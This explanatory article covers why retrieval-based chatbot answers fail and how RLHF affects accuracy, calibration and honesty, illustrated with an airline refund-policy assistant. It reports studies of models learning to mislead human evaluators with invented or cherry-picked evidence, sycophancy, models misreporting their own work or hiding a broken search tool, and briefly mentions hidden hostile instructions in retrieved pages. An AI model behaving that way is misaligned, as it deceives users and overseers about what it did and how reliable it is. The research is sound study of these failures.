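For the airline, the simplest design may be to search for the right policy page and give the model the whole page, which is short. Pasting all the airline's files into every prompt would include both bereavement policies without settling which one applies.

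## Why do answers with retrieved sources still go wrong?

An answer can come with a link and still be wrong, or be right while the link fails to support it. The search may miss the right passage, the model may misuse what the search found, and the citation may point to the wrong page. These losses multiply. Suppose the airline's search finds the current policy for 90% of questions, the model uses the policy correctly in 90% of those cases, and it cites the right page in 95% of the cases that are left:

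0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77

Only 77 answers in 100 are then both right and correctly cited, though no step fails more than one time in ten. Another 4 are right but have a bad citation. Some of the remaining 19 will also be right, because the model can produce the right answer from its training or by chance, but the customer can't tell which. A perfect search would raise the 77 to 86, and perfect citations only to 81.

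### The search misses the right passage

In February 2026, Stanford researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC News stories. The best two, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, got about 95% right, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). The researchers used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers, about 12% of all answers, by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant page, and in 32.7% it had answered from a page on the same topic that gave different details. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

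All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five regional services. They could read Hindi, but their searches often returned English pages. One question asked for India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi article gave as 7%. One chatbot found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%.

It is debatable whether that answer is wrong. The paper behind the audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), explains that such a label means only that the chatbot used a different source from the question's, not that it should have found the BBC's article. The BBC also tries to stop AI companies from copying its site, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. The airline's assistant has full access to the airline's files, but it can make the same kind of mistake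 if the search returns the student-fare page for a question about bereavement.

Chatbots did far worse on a simpler task a year earlier. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools one excerpt from each of 200 news articles and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. The researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

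The tools seldom reported that a search had failed. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, indicated uncertainty in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages. These results have limits, because the companies have since replaced these systems, each query ran only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation. Some publishers had blocked the tools' access, but a tool that can't reach an article should return no answer rather than an invented link.

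### The passages do not settle the question

A search can return relevant passages that still don't contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

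The definition can be applied without knowing the right answer, so software can use it while the system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. It labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a standard test of questions that require several facts.

Ideally a model would abstain in those cases. However, adding passages made models abstain less often:

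| Share of questions on which the model abstained | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Much of that drop is welcome, because the passages also let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. The models date from 2024, so the rates will have changed.

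Blocking every answer whose context is insufficient would also remove many correct answers, since the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes the answer came from training, sometimes the passages supplied the one fact the model lacked, and yes-or-no questions could be answered correctly by chance. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, a label for whether the context was sufficient and the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. Training models on examples of "I don't know" was less successful, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

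For the airline, this check would flag a question about a step-grandmother if the policy covers "immediate family" without defining it. It would also flag two contradictory policies if nothing shows which is current. It would not flag the old policy on its own, because "up to 30 days after the return flight" is a plausible answer to the traveller's question, and context can be sufficient even when it is false.

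### The sources disagree

When both policies reach the model, it has to choose between them, and it may also have learned a third rule in training. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research showing that models can often detect such conflicts but have trouble resolving them. They give more weight to how closely a page matches the question than to signs of credibility, such as scientific references. They also favour claims that appear often or fit what they learned in training, although a coherent and convincing text can still change their answer. If the airline's files contain three copies of the old policy and one of the new, the extra copies make the model more likely to use the old one, whether or not it still applies.

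SealQA itself tests models on questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Researchers in language processing wrote 254 such questions and revised each until several models failed it repeatedly. The core set consists of 111 questions that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and three other models never answered correctly in 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with search, which the researchers tested later, scored 43.2% on the core set. On all 254 questions, search helped some models and harmed others:

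| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 lost half its score when given search results, mainly on older and unchanging facts, where the results apparently drew it away from correct answers it could give without them. The comparison with the GPT models is not quite equal, because they used ChatGPT's own search while DeepSeek-R1 had Google results pasted into its prompt. Pasted results did not help GPT-4.1 either (14.6%), which suggests that models do better when developers have trained them to search.

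Longer reasoning did not reliably resolve the conflicts. OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on the core set at low, medium and high effort, and the highest and lowest scores differed by only six questions. Better search was not enough either, since GPT-4.1 scored just 48.0% even when Pham and colleagues supplied only the document with the right answer. Chatbots in the Stanford audit almost always answered correctly when they found the right page, but the audit asked for single details from a news story, whereas most SealQA questions require several steps, such as counting items or telling similar events apart.

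A question can also conflict with the sources. In a second test, the Stanford researchers made one detail in each question false, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading chatbots had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Flagging the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% and scored highest because its search often found the true facts anyway. A traveller who asks "Where do I send my claim after the flight?" assumes that claims can be made after the flight, and an assistant could find a genuine address without correcting that assumption.

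### Similar passages crowd out the right one

Developers sometimes supply many passages in the hope that one contains the answer. Pham and colleagues placed one useful document before 12, 20 or 30 others that looked relevant but did not help. As the number of unhelpful documents rose, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 6.3% and then 3.9%, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The extra documents also lengthened the average prompt from about 28,000 tokens to 70,000, so the test can't fully separate the effect of distraction from that of length.

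Earlier models also found facts more easily at the beginning or end of a long context than in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Pham and colleagues found no such dip. GPT-4.1 mini did about equally well wherever the useful document was, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better when that document came late. Moving the current policy to the top of the prompt may therefore achieve little with a newer model, and leaving out the student-fare page is likely to help more.

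### The citation does not support the sentence

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a Gemini model writes from web pages and Google shows above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that about one in nine claims in these summaries lacks support. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending search terms and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the pages that the overview cited.

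| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | A named ticket seller for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The release year of the film *Good Grief* |

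Unsupported claims cluster in the same overviews. Of the overviews, 42% were fully supported, whereas if unsupported claims fell at random, an overview with 13 claims, about the average, would be fully supported only 22% of the time. In about 3% of overviews, fewer than half the claims were supported. The credibility of the cited sites had little to do with how well they supported the claims, so more credible sources would not solve the problem.

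The 11% is probably too high because Xu and colleagues could not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also counted as unsupported because the cited page had changed before the researchers copied it. The checker itself agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts and never wrongly reported that support was missing.

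*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found far less support for statements in medical overviews than Xu and colleagues, who had found support for 94.8% of health claims. It examined 24,060 statements in 3,474 overviews, and about half of the statements had a citation that software could check. A checking model called HallOumi classified 47.1% of these as supported. HallOumi was stricter than human reviewers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of roughly 12 points either way.

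Part of that gap is probably because the two studies counted support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas the medical study looked only at the pages cited for the particular statement. A reader who doesn't find a claim on the page linked beside it is unlikely to open the other seven cited pages. Xu and colleagues' health figure also rests on only 74 overviews of trending topics.

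Answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less often. The AI company Oumi, which makes HallOumi, checked Google's AI Overviews for 4,326 factual questions before and after Google changed the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). But The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

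Google objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, on an old test with known errors, and that the questions did not resemble real searches. HallOumi's strictness in the medical study supports the first objection, so 56% may be too high. That strictness explains the rise less well, because the same checker graded both versions. In one of Oumi's examples, retold by razomua.media, an overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The correct year is 1986. Two of the three cited pages did not give the date, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave two different years.

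Specialist legal research tools have had similar problems. Some providers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with a method they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed a source's support. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without such a tool, but still did so between 17% and 33% of the time.

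For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists grade more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), ahead of inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing trouble, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers against less than 25% for each of the others, as ASIS International reports. The 45% is not an error rate in the usual sense, because a "significant problem" need not be a false statement and the graders worked for organisations with a stake in how chatbots treat their reporting.

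### The source itself is wrong

A model can interpret and cite a retrieved page correctly and still mislead the user because the page is false. According to TechSpot, a BBC journalist showed how easily this happens by publishing a blog post with invented facts, and Google's overviews then repeated the claims. A retrieved page can also contain hostile instructions, such as a hidden command to recommend a product.

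Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tracked how chatbots' answers change as the web changes. From February 2026 it asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about false claims, just before publishing its own fact check and again afterwards. In five months it counted 39 major errors. One Gemini model supported a false statement about King Charles with links to fake news articles. Three models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, but all three answered correctly once the fact check was online.

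Other answers still contained errors after a correction was available. Grok first attributed an invented quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. After the fact check appeared, it dropped the quotation but then denied that he was the mayor. Two Gemini models kept describing a fake picture of the Earth as genuine even though other models had found the correction.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more ordinary questions. For ten weeks in 2026, Full Fact staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim on the sensitive topics. But some answers gave old figures or policies as current, and others applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country. In a handful of cases a model clearly contradicted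 its earlier answers, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. The random draw of tokens and the pages returned by the search can both change from one day to the next, but a user who asks only once won't see those changes.

A company that controls its own collection can prevent many of these errors. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database of evidence currently the most promising approach to automated fact-checking, but notes that one is hard to build and keep current. The airline has a much smaller job because it only has to cover its own fares.

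### Are the tests fair?

AI companies and others have objected that these tests use unusually hard questions. This is true of SealQA, whose questions were revised until models failed them. It is also partly true of Oumi's analysis, which used SimpleQA, a set of questions OpenAI had selected to be difficult for GPT-4. Neither gives an everyday error rate. The objection applies less to Xu and colleagues, who used trending searches, or to the Tow Center, whose task was easy for an ordinary search engine. Trending searches are an imperfect sample too, since half of them were about sport.

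Another objection is that the tested models were out of date. Google told Full Fact that the fact-checkers had used old Gemini models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. OpenAI likewise said the test did not reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience. Full Fact's sample included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also made errors, but the two older models made many of the mistakes on its list.

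Newer systems have improved. On questions about the BBC's own news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds of BBC research in 2025. The Stanford audit found even better results in 2026, but it was not a follow-up to the broadcasters' study. The audit used multiple-choice questions, and accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Oumi's results suggest that citations may not improve along with accuracy.

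SealQA is one of the few tests with a human baseline. Five researchers answered a sample of 50 questions using Google, with a limit of 15 minutes each. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%, compared with 28.0% for o3. GPT-5 later scored 63.8% on the full set, close to the best researcher's score on the sample, but by then the questions were public and it could have found the answers online. A low score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a person would do better.

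The evidence on AI Overviews lacks a comparison with what people would otherwise have read. The Decoder argues that the summaries should be judged by whether users end up with more correct information than they would have without them. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre point out that ordinary search results can mislead too. They found that 12.5% of overviews on the "15-minute cities" conspiracy theory treated its false claims as one side of a legitimate debate, but they also found problems in the ranked results.

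The airline could run its own comparison by giving the assistant and its claims staff the same 200 real questions and the same files, then having someone check every answer and cited page against the current policy. If it also recorded which step caused each wrong answer, it would know whether to fix the search, the instructions or the files.

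## What does training on human feedback do to accuracy and honesty?

After its initial training on text, a model continues documents and doesn't necessarily answer questions. If a traveller asks, "Can I claim the discount after my flight?", it may write three more questions, because a page of frequently asked questions would continue that way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned such models into assistants by training them to give answers people prefer. People usually prefer accurate answers when they can recognise them, but when they can't, the training rewards answers that merely look right.

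### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard procedure in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with judgements from about 40 contractors. It has four steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations through ordinary next-token training.
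2. The model writes four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors rank them. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the contractors' choices.
4. The model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

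In the third step, the scores r(a) and r(b) of two answers to the same prompt determine how likely a person is to prefer a:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The sigmoid function turns any number, here the gap between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the function gives to the choices people made. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

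The fourth step maximises

average reward − β × D(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of this step. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀:

D(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and D is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Without this penalty, the model could start producing strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model has learned only from answers like those people ranked.

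### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose that the airline's policy is not in the context and the assistant has only two possible replies. One is confident and wrong: "Yes, you can claim within 30 days of your return flight." The other is hedged and right: "I think you have to apply before departure, but please check the current policy." Raters who don't know the policy prefer the confident reply 60% of the time. The reward model that fits those choices gives it a higher score, by

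ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The fourth step has an exact optimum, where the probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Training to this optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the confident reply against the hedged one by e^(0.405/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1.

If the assistant gave the confident reply 10% of the time before this training, the odds go from 1 to 9 to about 58 to 9, so it now gives that reply 87% of the time. The change raises the average reward by 0.31 and costs only 0.16 in divergence. The result depends heavily on β:

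| β | Odds multiplied by | Confident wrong replies at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |
| 0.02 | More than 600 million | Almost 100% |

Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. In practice, a single preference rarely has such an extreme effect, because training stops well short of the optimum and the reward model has to fit many prompts at once. But the formula explains how a mild bias in the raters can become a strong bias in the model.

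By the same arithmetic, if 60% of raters had preferred the hedged reply, training would have divided the odds of the confident one by 58. Both biases occur in practice. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined human preference datasets in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. But InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had instructed the contractors to reward humility about what the model knew.

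### What InstructGPT gained

RLHF made GPT-3 far more useful. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Some of the gains were in accuracy and groundedness. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. They found that 41% of GPT-3's answers contained information that wasn't in the text, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

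The comparisons were not the only cause of this improvement. A version trained only on the demonstrations made up less information than one that also went through reinforcement learning, although people preferred the latter overall. Imitating careful answers apparently taught the model to keep to the text, and learning from preferences undid part of that. The preferences were also noisy, since two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

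RLHF also adds little knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it. The model learns the facts in its initial training, and the later stages mostly affect which of them it states and how.

### Answers that persuade the rater

Raters can only reward what they notice. To test the consequences, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct.

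After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the simple tests that the evaluators wrote. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but these changes earned higher rewards.

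The evaluators would have caught more errors with more time, and larger models might behave differently. But raters who produce training data are usually short of time too, and the problem should get worse as answers get harder to check. The airline could reduce the problem by giving its raters the current policy page. A rater who has read "Customers must apply before departure" is much less likely to choose the reply about 30 days.

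Other features of an answer can earn rewards in the same way. Raters may favour answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy, and long answers are more likely to contain something a grader is looking for. OpenAI corrects for length on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. HealthBench scores answers against fixed criteria rather than by preference, so length can raise scores even without tired or careless raters.

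### Why calibration gets worse

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* measured how much calibration GPT-4 lost after RLHF. It grouped the model's answers to part of MMLU by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average gap rose from 0.7 percentage points before RLHF to 7.4 points after it.

The formula for the optimum suggests one reason. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. A is still right only 60% of the time, so the model's first choice is as accurate as before, but its 92% probability no longer shows how likely it is to be right.

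Much of the lost information may be recoverable. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that flattening all the probabilities of an RLHF-trained model with a single constant largely repaired its calibration. Developers can do this if they have access to the probabilities, but a customer who reads "You have 30 days" sees the same confident sentence whether the model's probability was 60% or 99%.

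### Why models guess

Human raters are only part of the explanation for confident errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher on average than one that answers "I don't know".

Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10% of them right.

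| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 64 | 28 |

Under the usual scoring, the guesser ranks first despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed widely used benchmarks and found that almost none gave credit for admitting uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, makes the same criticism and adds that the incentive to guess affects labs as well as models. It also notes that guessing is less of a problem in work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

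Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence, p, is above the stated threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

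They want this scoring in the main tests that companies compete on. They argue that a separate test of hallucination does little good if dozens of others still reward guessing. The right threshold varies with the task. An airline might set it at 50% for a question about which terminal has a café, but at 90% for one about a refund.

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't improve its judgment of when to. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will still answer at a 90% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, and it will lose an average of 2 points per question (0.7 − 0.3 × 9). Better scoring therefore needs to be combined with better calibration.

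### Accuracy and willingness to guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test from Artificial Analysis that separates what a model knows from how readily it guesses. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main measure is an index from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

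Artificial Analysis released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all the questions correctly, but its net score was only 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.

That rate doesn't mean that 11% of Carbon's answers were false. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. To compare the two models, it is easier to convert their scores into answers per 100 questions. For Fable, the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so 68 − 46 gives 22 wrong answers. For Carbon, let A be the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones:

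A − W = 54 and W = 0.11 × (100 − A)

Solving these gives about 59 right and 5 wrong.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Fable gave 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. By the company's definition, Fable's hallucination rate was about 69% (22 out of 32), which sounds far worse than 22 errors in 100 questions. When Fable gave a definite answer, it was wrong about one time in four, compared with one time in 14 for Carbon.

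Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. These are their approximate scores under different penalties:

| Penalty per wrong answer | Matching threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both models, since either might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated a high penalty.

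A model with a very low hallucination rate isn't necessarily useful either. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. It can't have scored more than 46, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Successive versions of a model can move along this trade-off without improving on it. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. However, when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. Per 100 questions, that is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the index did not change, although accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

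The results probably don't come from memorised questions. Across 86 models, scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. But the test measures recall from training, so an assistant with the right policy page in its context should make far fewer errors.

Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the reform that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Its general ranking of models now includes this test, weighting accuracy at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. With those weights, Carbon would score about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Fable about 8.4, but Fable would lead if only accuracy counted.

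### Rewarding facts and abstention

Developers can also change what training rewards, for example by replacing the rater's overall impression with a check of each claim. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to the same prompt, such as a request for a biography. Software split each answer into separate claims, estimated how many were true and marked the more factual answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs, without human raters. The trained model's share of false claims was 58% lower than that of the same-size Llama 2 chat model in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions.

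They trained the model with direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. It rearranges the formula for the optimum so that the reward depends only on the two models:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Training can therefore adjust the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

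A model can exploit a reward for factual claims by saying less, which can lower its share of false claims. For example, "Moffatt was a passenger" is less likely to contain an error than a full account of the case. Developers therefore need to count true claims as well as false ones.

A second approach rewards abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. Compared with reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, it reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four tests of factual knowledge. This supports the explanation for Tülu's results in *AbstentionBench*, where the model got worse at abstaining after a training stage that rewarded only correct answers. But if abstaining earned almost as much as a right answer, the model would learn to decline nearly everything.

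A model can also learn to report how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% confidence, but only 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. In their experiments, calibration improved substantially and accuracy stayed about the same, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The airline's software could then send any answer below 90% confidence to the claims desk.

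OpenAI's models of 2025 show how much abstention can change the number of errors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, OpenAI expects hallucinations to remain but wants a model that is unsure to use outside tools, ask for help or stop. When it announced Kalai and colleagues' paper, OpenAI published results for two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, its set of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives figures for the main GPT-5 chat model on the same test:

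| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 44% | 52% | 4% |

The last column for GPT-5 assumes that both published rates are shares of all the questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5 thinking mini by 2 points, although it made almost three times as many errors. The larger GPT-5 answered twice as many questions correctly as either, but it rarely abstained and so gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as GPT-5 thinking mini. The October version of GPT-5 came with changes to how it handled sensitive conversations, such as those about mental health, and its factual scores were worse. Although small, the difference is a reason to retest accuracy after further training for any purpose.

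### What the companies report in 2026

In OpenAI's test on conversations that users had reported for factual errors, GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. These conversations are unusually prone to errors, so error rates in the test are much higher than in ordinary use.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's announcement of Astra first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Within hours, the page showed 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back. Sol's rate thus went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times and back, though OpenAI disclosed no change to the model. The company said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and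 set-up. A 2-point variation matters little for a score of 80%, but it is half of a 4% error rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't state how many items the hallucination test contains.

OpenAI also tests its models for honesty. A model is dishonest if it misrepresents its own work, for example by claiming to have checked a page it never opened. Repeating a false rule it has learned is inaccurate but not dishonest. In one test, OpenAI gave its models a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such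 behaviour in its products. The first test matters more for the airline, because a traveller can't tell whether "No, you must apply before departure" came from the current policy or from a model whose search had failed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports less even progress. When it tested Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such an answer misleads the user about how reliable it is, even when it is right.

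Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. According to Anthropic, it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Artificial Analysis found something similar for Fable 5.1. These results suggest that newer models aren't automatically better at recognising what they don't know.

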